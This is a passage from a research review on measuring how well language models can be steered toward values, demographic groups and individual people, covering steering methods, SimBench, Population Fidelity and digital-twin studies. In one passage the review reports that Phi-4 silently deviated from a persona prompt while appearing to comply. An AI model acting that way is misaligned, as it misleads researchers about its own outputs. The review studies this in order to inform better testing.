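Range also depends on how precisely the tester specifies the behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three levels of precision. For a personality target such as autonomy, the model must express autonomy at the first level, express it through self-directed choice at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third.

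A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the instruction and reading fluently. The scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 2 but an ordinary average of 3. The table shows the personality results averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Difference of means is the common averaging method for activations, and RePS trains a steering direction on pairs of good and bad answers.

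| Steering method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 |
| Difference of means | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 |

Activation methods did about as well as a plain prompt until the target became a particular word, when they largely failed. In the other two domains, sentiment and language features, they usually did somewhat worse at the second level too.

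For values, the second level matters more than the third, because someone who asks for a defence of tradition based on family duty wants a particular kind of argument, and few users need a particular word. The personality results at the second level are fairly encouraging, although the benchmark contains only eight targets per level in each domain.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Mapping a model's range by trial and error requires generating many full answers, most of which may fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ASTEER, a collection of 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. It covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as understeered if the concept was missing, successful if the answer expressed it coherently, or oversteered if the answer no longer made sense.

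As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, it was 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. The strengths that worked varied widely between concepts, so a tester who uses one fixed strength for every value may conclude that a model can't be moved far when the strength was poorly chosen. Formatting targets such as emojis were harder to steer toward than personas and topics, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' poor results for exact wording.

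Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from activations during the first six tokens of an answer. It compares the activations with and without steering at several layers, the successive stages of the model's computation. On concepts absent from its training data, it had a macro-F1 score of about 0.72 for difference-of-means steering and 0.65 to 0.69 for a second method. Macro-F1 weighs the three outcomes equally, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier detected oversteering well but labelled 20–37% of successes as understeered.

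That was accurate enough to speed up the search for a workable strength. By trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt and concept, the researchers reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens. When mapping values, a tester could use the predictor to narrow the search but would still need to score full answers near the floor and ceiling.

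A prediction is also possible before the model writes anything. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* compares activations for texts that show a behaviour with activations for texts that don't. It calculates a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the total variance within the groups, so it is high when the groups are far apart and tightly clustered. Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, it correlated at 0.76 with the slope of the response to steering. The ratio is useful for screening, but it predicts how quickly a model's behavior starts to change under steering, not how far it can change. The study used only multiple-choice answers and did not check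 whether the models could still write fluently.

### Whether a wide range is desirable

A novelist, or a researcher simulating a survey, may need a model to express views that its developer would never want as a default. The same ability lets people produce propaganda for those views, a misuse that Kim and colleagues warn about. A higher range score is therefore not always better, and the tester has to check which positions are missing and how the model avoids them.

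One of their prompts described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, and asked whether this person would donate money to charity or spend it on a luxury. Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role, saying that doing so could normalize harmful attitudes. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, and Grok 4 chose to spend it all on the luxury. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 both count as hard to steer here, but only Claude told the user that it was not following the prompt. Phi-4's answer is a worse failure for someone running a simulation, because it looks like valid data.

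Models refused more often when asked to reject a value more strongly. Refusals were relatively frequent for Claude 4 Sonnet and gpt-oss and rare for Grok 4. For most models, giving sample texts instead of naming the value reduced refusals but also made the extreme shifts smaller.

Testers should therefore report refusals separately from the floor, and developers should list the positions they intend a model to refuse to portray before anyone tests the model. Despising one's own family may belong on that list, but caring little for conformity, or favouring a larger army as a liberal, probably doesn't, since many people hold those views.

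## Comparing steered answers with the opinions of demographic groups

Members of a demographic group rarely all agree. If the steering target is Catholics over 65, the tester finds what share of them chose each answer in a survey, then checks how closely the steered model's answers match those shares.

The tester starts with a survey that records the relevant attributes and asks questions on which the groups differ. Each group's distribution of answers is only an estimate. If a share $p$ of $n$ respondents agree with a statement, the standard error is

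$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.5 percentage points for an evenly split group of 400 people and 7.9 for a group of 40. Even a perfect model would miss the smaller group's recorded figure by about 6 points on average. Narrow groups soon run into this limit. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, test one attribute at a time because combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 leave too few respondents.

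Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, also calculate each score between two separate samples of people to measure how much error comes from sampling alone. Even a perfect simulation would have this error. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, count a difference between two groups as real only if it is at least 5 points and its 95% interval, calculated by resampling the respondents 10,000 times, excludes zero. A Pew poll on economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents, contained 1,281 such differences.

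The tester can then steer the model by naming the group and asking how its members would answer, or by describing individual members one at a time and pooling the answers. Either way, the tester should also score the unsteered answers and a few simple guesses, such as an even split and the whole population's average.

### The SimBench score

SimBench combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls and personality tests to moral dilemmas, with participants from more than 130 countries. Its score compares the model's error with the error of an even split:

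$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P, Q)}{\text{TVD}(P, U)}\right)$$

$P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's, $U$ is the even split and TVD is the total variation distance. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy, 30% are neutral and 10% oppose it, while the model gives 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's distance from the group is 0.10. An even split, with a third for each option, has a distance of 0.27, so the model scores 62.5. A perfect match scores 100, and a model farther from the group than an even split scores below zero.

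This formula is undefined when people are evenly split, because the denominator is then zero. The published scores therefore use the average distance for the whole dataset as the denominator. If that average were 0.20, the same answers would score 50, so a question's score depends partly on the other questions in its dataset.

Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, so the Wasserstein distance used for OpinionQA is a better choice for ordered answers. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives the normalized earth mover's distance (nEMD). For example, a group's answers might be 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% oppose, while one model gives 50%, 30% and 20% and a second gives 50%, 40% and 10%. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the group. But in the first, a tenth of the answers move two steps, from support to opposition, while in the second they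 move only one step, to neutral. The largest possible Wasserstein distance with three options is 2, so nEMD is 0.10 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

### What SimBench found

Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even split across the answer options. Scores rose with model size, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Models did better on stated opinions than on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas.

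Models generally scored lower when steered toward a specific group than when predicting the whole population's answers to the same questions. The average loss ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 points across the five models compared. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at 9.9 points, and smallest for groups defined by gender, at 1.2. The test used questions on which groups differed most, so the losses are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

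The researchers also compared 13 pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as human answers became more divided and disappeared when they were about as divided as a 75–25 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the pretrained ones. According to their analysis, tuning adds about 6.5 points directly, probably because models follow the request better, and subtracts about 1.7 points by making the models' answers too concentrated.

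That pattern doesn't prove that pretrained models contain more information about divided opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models tend to spread their answers evenly whatever the question, so they would match a divided group by accident. The comparison also used different answer formats, with token probabilities for the pretrained models and verbalized percentages for the tuned ones.

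The SimBench models date from 2025 or earlier, but tests of newer models show similar weaknesses. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared simulated and human answers in 15 social science studies. General-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average errors of 0.125 to 0.164 in their answer distributions, while a specialised model called Chiron had an error of 0.076. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that newer models were only modestly better and that smaller models often beat larger ones from the same family. Model size may therefore help less on a single topic than across SimBench.

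### Population Fidelity

SimBench scores each group separately, so it doesn't measure whether a model reproduces the differences between groups. *Machine bias*, a 2025 paper by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, examined those differences by dividing World Values Survey respondents into as many as 687 small groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and steering models toward each group. The models' answers were very similar across groups. For Mixtral 8x7B, the median distance between two groups' answers about happiness was 0.033, compared with 0.115 for the human respondents.

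Whether a group seemed well represented depended largely on how close its opinions were to the model's average answer. The favoured groups also varied by model and topic. Boelaert and colleagues called this pattern *machine bias* to distinguish it from a consistent preference for certain groups.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *POPULATION FIDELITY*, reproduced the published results from the original model answers. They then generated new answers with a compressed version of Mixtral. Results based on token probabilities were equivalent to the originals, but those based on sampled answers differed clearly on two of the four questions.

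Their own framework scores three things. With $s_i$ as group $i$'s answers in the survey and $m_i$ as the model's answers for that group, *accuracy* is one minus the average distance between them:

$$S_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{nEMD}(s_i, m_i)$$

*Adaptability* is about the amount of variation between groups. It starts from the ratio

$$A = \frac{\text{median}_{i<j}\,\text{nEMD}(m_i, m_j)}{\text{median}_{i<j}\,\text{nEMD}(s_i, s_j)}$$

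and the score is $A$ or $1/A$, whichever is smaller, so halving the differences is as bad as doubling them. *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of pairwise distances, with negative values counted as zero. It is high if the groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

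The table simplifies an example from the paper and adds a last row. Three groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and overall agreement is 50% in every row.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 60% | | | | |
| Differences erased | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences exaggerated | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
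| B and C swapped | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C swapped | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The first three models are equally accurate, although one erases the differences between groups, one doubles them and one assigns them to the wrong groups. The model in the last row gives groups A and C each other's opinions and still gets the best overall score, because structure depends on how far apart the groups are, not on which side each one takes. This is a weakness in the framework, so testers should also report how many differences are reversed.

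Across 164 combinations of model version, question and answer format, median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have scored between 0.85 and 0.92 on accuracy, depending on the question, and only seven combinations did better than that. The structure figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because some of the differences between human groups are sampling noise that no model could predict. The happiness question, for example, had 26,981 respondents in 687 groups, or about 39 per group. Comparing two halves of each group's respondents would show how high a structure score is possible.

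da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on survey answers from Germany and, separately, from Mexico. Neither version improved the overall score on average. Within Mexico, the Mexican version moved closer to the country's average answers by 0.038, but the overall score fell by 0.010. Median adaptability among Mexican groups dropped from 0.62 to 0.42, and structure hardly changed. A test of national averages alone would have counted this as progress.

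### How strongly group membership predicts answers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *WHEN SYNTHETIC USERS FAIL*, tested whether models can stand in for customers or citizens. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. For comparison, they built simple predictors from other respondents' answers, including a table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. None of the models predicted individuals' answers better than that table.

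For groups, they measured how much of the variation in answers group membership explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}$$

$\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. The *stereotyping index* is the model's $\eta^2$ minus the human $\eta^2$. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stereotyped more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

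The researchers then asked what would happen if a team used the simulated answers to decide which group to target. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones.
- The model picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones.
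- In 28% of international cases, the model showed a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by 10 points or less.

One of these invented gaps was on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real people's answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74 points.

Small samples probably account for some of the smaller effects. The human figures use the full surveys, but the model figures use only about 100 simulated respondents per question. With seven groups and 100 answers, chance alone produces an $\eta^2$ of about 6%, and the median stereotyping index on the American questions was only 3 to 10 percentage points. Chance also widens the gaps between the highest and lowest groups when groups are small. It can't explain a figure of 67%, and is unlikely to explain a 74-point gap.

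### Why models seem both to flatten and to exaggerate

Other studies from 2026 also disagree about whether models make groups too similar or too different. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. But Wang and colleagues found that models shrank differences between groups to about a fifth of their size among real people.

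| Study | What it compared | How the models answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Real differences across many attributes, on inequality and national identity | Mostly probabilities of each option | About a fifth of human size |
| Bang and colleagues | Democrats and Republicans, on policy and social issues | Token probabilities, or sampled answers for GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 to 2.2 times human size |
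| Chen and colleagues | Highest and lowest groups, on social attitudes and values | Single answers and stated percentages | Typically 1.3 to 4.7 times human size |
| da Silva and colleagues | Hundreds of small groups, on four questions | Token probabilities and sampled answers | Too little variation in 43 of 52 cases for models without cultural fine-tuning |

Part of the disagreement comes from how differences between groups are measured. Suppose two groups of equal size average 4.0 and 5.5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Group membership then explains 20% of the variation in answers. If a model answers 4 for every member of the first group and 5 for every member of the second, the gap shrinks by a third, but membership now explains 100% of the variation. The model has understated both the difference between the groups and the variation within them.

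In the study by Bang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol overstated the gap between Democrats and Republicans, at 2.2 times the human gap, and understated the spread within each party, at 41% of the human spread. Party therefore explained 7.6 times as much variation in the model's answers as it does in people's. The model may have made each simulated person's answers too consistent because it answered all the questions for that person at once.

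The choice of comparisons also affects the results. Wang and colleagues looked only at differences that exist among people, so their method would not detect a gap that appears only in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues did count such gaps. A model can shrink real differences and also produce false ones, which is consistent with the low structure scores in Population Fidelity.

How researchers collect a model's answers can also turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a Democrat agrees with a statement and a 40% probability that a Republican does. The gap is 20 points when measured from these probabilities. It is 100 points if each simulated person gives the model's most likely answer, because every Democrat then agrees and every Republican disagrees. However, the two open models that Bang and colleagues tested exaggerated the party gap even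 when the researchers used token probabilities, so answer format isn't the only cause.

The remaining disagreement probably reflects the topic and the group. When Wang and colleagues put people's demographic profiles in the prompt, the median model reproduced 76% of real differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. A statistical model trained on human answers to the same questions reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Differences by household income kept 71% of their size in the Pew poll, while differences in attitudes between religious groups had a median of zero. Some were reversed. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so.

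These models answered largely from the demographic label. The researchers tested this by pairing each respondent's earlier answers with another respondent's profile. Among real people, those earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own certain investments than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model's answers, this gap was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income shown in the profile and 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income. Relying on the label works when it predicts the answer well, as income does for investments, but it exaggerates group differences when the stereotype is stronger than the real link. This may have happened with politics and confidence in banks.

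An average over all attributes and topics can hide these opposite errors. It is more informative to report each attribute separately, with the size and direction of its group differences and the spread within each group.

### When overall accuracy is enough

Some users need only the total. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes measuring an opinion from forecasting an outcome such as a vote count. A forecaster can use any model that predicts well, even one that doesn't involve asking people. Someone drafting a questionnaire may only want to know which questions everyone will answer in nearly the same way.

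Asking for a distribution directly seems to work best for such uses. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had GPT-4o mini predict answers to 84 policy questions for 20 groups defined by ideology, gender and race. Asking it for percentages gave a closer match than simulating individuals in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The size of the error was also easier to predict from the question and the group, so a pollster could judge in advance where the method was likely to fail.

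However, steered models don't always estimate overall opinion accurately. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the open models' answers differed from the population's by 22 to 51 points of total variation distance when the models had only people's earlier answers, and adding demographic profiles typically reduced the error by less than a point. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) describes a Pew test of "digital twins", which are models prompted with a real person's profile and earlier answers. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

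Testing a model on past polls can also overstate how well it will do on new questions. GPT-4o mini's training data ran to October 2023, seven months after the survey used by Gong and colleagues first came out, so the data may have included summaries of the results. A safer test uses questions that pollsters first asked after the model's training data ended. Unlike an election forecast, which can be checked against the vote count, a simulated opinion on a new policy can be checked only by surveying real people.

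## Comparing steered answers with one person's views

A model can reproduce a group's opinions exactly and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with a statement, and two models predict each person's answer without any information about that person. The first assigns 60 "agree" answers and 40 "disagree" answers at random. It matches the group's distribution exactly, but on average it is right about only 52 people. The second predicts "agree" for everyone, so it is right about 60 people but gets the distribution badly wrong.

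When the steering target is one person, testers usually build a digital twin from an interview with that person or from some of their earlier answers. They then ask the twin other questions and compare its answers with the person's own.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Many studies score a prediction by its distance from the person's answer. Suppose the average answers to two questions are 70 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a person answers 80 and 25. A predictor that returns the averages misses by 10 and 5, so it scores 92.5 out of 100 without using any information about the person. A second predictor predicts 95 and 10. It correctly places the person above average on the first question and below average on the second, but it scores only 85.

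Correlation can mislead in the same way if the tester calculates it across the questions one person answered. The averages in this example rise and fall with the person's answers, so they correlate perfectly. Calculating it across people, separately for each question, removes this advantage because each question's average is the same for everyone.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and correlation across people. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and the full persona contained all those answers.

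| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the full persona and the demographic facts was not statistically significant, but the correlations show that the extra answers helped the model tell people apart slightly better.

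### The parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separate what a model knows about a question from what it knows about a person. They treat person $p$'s answer to item $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$z_{pi} = \mu_i + \theta_p + \gamma_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

The *item mean* $\mu_i$ is the average human answer to question $i$. The *person signal* $\theta_p$ is the person's stable tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* $\gamma_{pi}$ is the stable part of their answer that is specific to that question. The last term, $\varepsilon_{pi}$, is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next.

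Suppose the person in the example answers again a month later and gives 76 and 27. Averaged over both occasions, their answers are 8 points above the mean on the first question and 4 below it on the second. The average of those two deviations, +2, is the person signal, and the remaining +6 and −6 are the person-by-item signal.

| | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Answer |
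|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first time | 70 | +2 | +6 | +2 | 80 |
| Question 1, a month later | 70 | +2 | +6 | −2 | 76 |
| Question 2, first time | 30 | +2 | −6 | −1 | 25 |
| Question 2, a month later | 30 | +2 | −6 | +1 | 27 |

An average of two answers still contains some noise, so real estimates need many people and questions. The person-by-item signal, such as someone supporting higher taxes but opposing rent control, matters most for steering toward a perspective.

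To score predictions without rewarding knowledge of the item means, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human mean from both the answer $z_{pi}$ and the prediction $\hat{z}_{pi}$. They then square the correlation between the results across all people and items:

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \text{Corr}^2\left(z_{pi} - \mu_i,\ \hat{z}_{pi} - \mu_i\right)$$

A value of 1 means the model's deviations and people's deviations have a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Because the correlation is squared, a model that reversed everyone's views would also score 1, so the tester has to check that the unsquared correlation is positive. The measure also doesn't depend on scale, so a model can score well while making everyone's views too mild or too extreme.

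### How much models recover

Ahn and colleagues applied this measure to predictions from four public datasets. One contains most of the studies by Peng and colleagues. Another, Twin-2K-500, contains the earlier survey answers of 2,058 Americans, including the people in those studies. The others are a 2016 US election survey and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The item means in the table come only from other participants' answers. Accuracy is defined slightly differently in each dataset, so it is comparable only within a row.

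| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of item means | De-meaned $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In every dataset, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model. The models' predictions still contained some information about individuals. Randomly reassigning GPT-4.1's predictions to other people in the same study reduced de-meaned $R^2$ from 4.4% to at most 0.036% in 10,000 attempts.

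No model can predict the noise in people's deviations from the item means, so a low score matters less when there is more noise. The noise can be estimated in Twin-2K-500 because participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Stable signal accounted for 61.2% of the variance in the deviations, with 54.8 percentage points from person-by-item signal and 6.4 from person signal. The highest possible de-meaned $R^2$ was therefore 61.2%, and the model's 5.3% was about 9% of that.

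The model recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% of the first and 58% of the second, but the model was not given those answers. Most of what the model missed was therefore lasting differences between people, not random variation in their answers.

### More information, newer models and fine-tuning

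Adding information to the persona helped a little. On the studies by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1's de-meaned $R^2$ was 0.1% with no persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full persona. Replacing the full persona with a summary of the person's psychological traits gave 2.5%, little better than demographics alone.

Newer models did no better overall. With the full persona and default randomness settings, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and DeepSeek 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4.1. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) also tested several newer open models on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations across people were below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, the correlations were no better than chance.

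The relevance of the information seems to matter more than its quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire, using only the information most relevant to the traits it measured worked nearly as well as using everything they had about each person.

The survey records also contain useful information that the language models miss. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on the records and other participants' answers to each target question. It reached a de-meaned $R^2$ of 9.0% on the studies by Peng and colleagues and 15.4% on Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The regression had an advantage, however, because the language models had no examples of how other people answered those questions.

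Fine-tuning can bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of human answers while making the model worse at representing individuals, so checking only variety can be misleading. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the person-by-item signal it recovered from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance in deviations. For GPT-4.1-mini on Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning reduced that signal from 5.7 to 0.5 points.

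### Interview-based agents

The most encouraging results come from a Stanford project that builds agents from long interviews. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that the original agents matched interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the interviewees matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the project's current paper, includes updated results with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society, for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

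Claude chose the same answer as the person 60.4% of the time when given the person's demographics, 69.4% when given the interview, and 72.8% when given both the interview and survey answers. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have matched the person's answer 59.3% of the time, so demographics added almost nothing, while the interview and survey answers made Claude's predictions of individuals' answers considerably more accurate.

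Another measure supports the same conclusion. On questions with ordered options, the combined simulation's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.64, while people's own answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.76. These are polychoric correlations, which treat the options as sections of an underlying continuous scale. They are usually higher than ordinary correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found.

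In this study, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model had the interviews and surveys. But the training data included other participants' answers to the questions being tested, which a tester won't have for a new question. This can make a large difference. A model fine-tuned on 170 studies from SocSci210 had a de-meaned $R^2$ of 7.6% on those studies and 0.7% on 40 new ones.

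*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports stronger results than Peng and colleagues did. The study gave open models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. Qwen 3's average correlation across people rose from 0.30 when it was given demographics to 0.59 when it was given all the answers. However, only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about subjects like work, migration, housing and income, where one fact about a person's life often implies another.

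Their study also found that personas made from the person's original questions and answers produced higher accuracy than a written summary for every model when all the information was included. The summary changed the answer "does not apply at all" to "does not", which lost the strength of the person's view. Correlations hardly changed on average, so the original answers mainly helped the models match the level of the person's ratings.

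### How both sets of numbers can be true

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original Twin-2K-500 twins reached 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of people's own retest accuracy. This accuracy seems hard to reconcile with recovering only a tenth of the person-by-item signal.

The explanation is that dividing by retest accuracy does not remove the credit for knowing the average answer. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the Twin-2K-500 score, the model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy and the item means reached 92.6%. A more informative figure is how much of the gap between an impersonal guess and the retest the model closes:

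$$G = \frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}{A_{\text{retest}} - A_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$A$ is accuracy, and the baseline uses no information about the person. This formula gives very different results for the two projects when applied to their published averages.

| Test and predictor | Accuracy | Share of retest accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, most common answer | 59.3 | 75% | 0% |
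| General Social Survey, demographics | 60.4 | 76% | 5% |
| General Social Survey, interview | 69.4 | 87% | 50% |
| General Social Survey, interview and survey | 72.8 | 92% | 67% |
| Twin-2K-500, item means | 75.6 | 93% | 0% |
| Twin-2K-500, survey records | 72.7 | 89% | −48% |

The interview agents and the Twin-2K-500 model reach similar shares of retest accuracy, but only the interview agents beat the impersonal guess. Scoring may explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey score requires an exact match, whereas most of the Twin-2K-500 score gives partial credit for near misses, which favours average answers. Claude Opus 5.5 is also a much newer model than GPT-4.1-mini.

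The results also depend on which questions are asked. Park and colleagues found no benefit from giving Claude interviews and surveys when it predicted the same people's choices in economic games. Its average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 when the people themselves were retested. Twin-2K-500's repeated questions also include many decision-making experiments, which have little obvious connection to a person's profile.

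In such experiments, a model can reproduce the average result without predicting which people differ from that average. Wang and colleagues examined a classic test of whether describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes people's choices. The description affected the twins about as much as it affected people, with standardized effects of 0.94 for the twins and 0.76 for people. Yet among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The median correlation across the tasks the researchers examined was 0.028.

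### Policy views and other answers

The part of Twin-2K-500 most relevant to steering toward perspectives is a set of ten questions about whether participants support particular policies. The signal recovered on these questions was much larger than on others.

| Question set | Person-by-item signal available | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
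| Estimates of public support for them | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The figures are percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set. On policy support, the model recovered about a quarter of the available signal, or a third of what the person's own earlier answers recovered. On the other 29 questions, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to those also contained plenty of stable signal. An overall score therefore understates how well a model can be steered toward someone's policy views and overstates how well it represents the rest of their behaviour.

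Some political questions in the 2016 election survey were more predictable than others. The squared correlation was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but 0.05% for patriotism. Ideology and party are closely related to many other facts in a political profile. If a test consists mostly of such questions, a model could score well by predicting which side a person is on, even if it can't predict where the person disagrees with that side.

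Ahn and colleagues could not determine whether the personas lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. When the prompt doesn't mention a policy, asking the person one or two closely related questions is probably more useful than adding another long personality questionnaire.

### People with unusual traits

Average error can also hide poor results for people far from the norm. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as each person. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample.

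GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of participants with the highest openness scores and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The median openness score was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that assumed everyone was open to experience would look accurate on average. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

Di Cursi and colleagues then put the person's actual trait scores in the prompt, so the models no longer had to infer them. GPT-4 did better than the population baseline for low, middle and high scorers on extraversion and neuroticism. Its results were less consistent on the other traits, and the three smaller models often stayed close to the baseline for people at one end of the scale or the other. Expressing a known profile is therefore part of the difficulty, along with inferring it from text. All four models are old, and newer ones may handle explicit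 profiles better.

Zhang and Ma found the same bias toward the middle in newer models. Across all their Twin-2K-500 tasks, the models tended to guess too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. An assistant with this bias would serve people with ordinary views best, even though people with unusual views have the most to gain from steering.

### Testing fidelity to individuals

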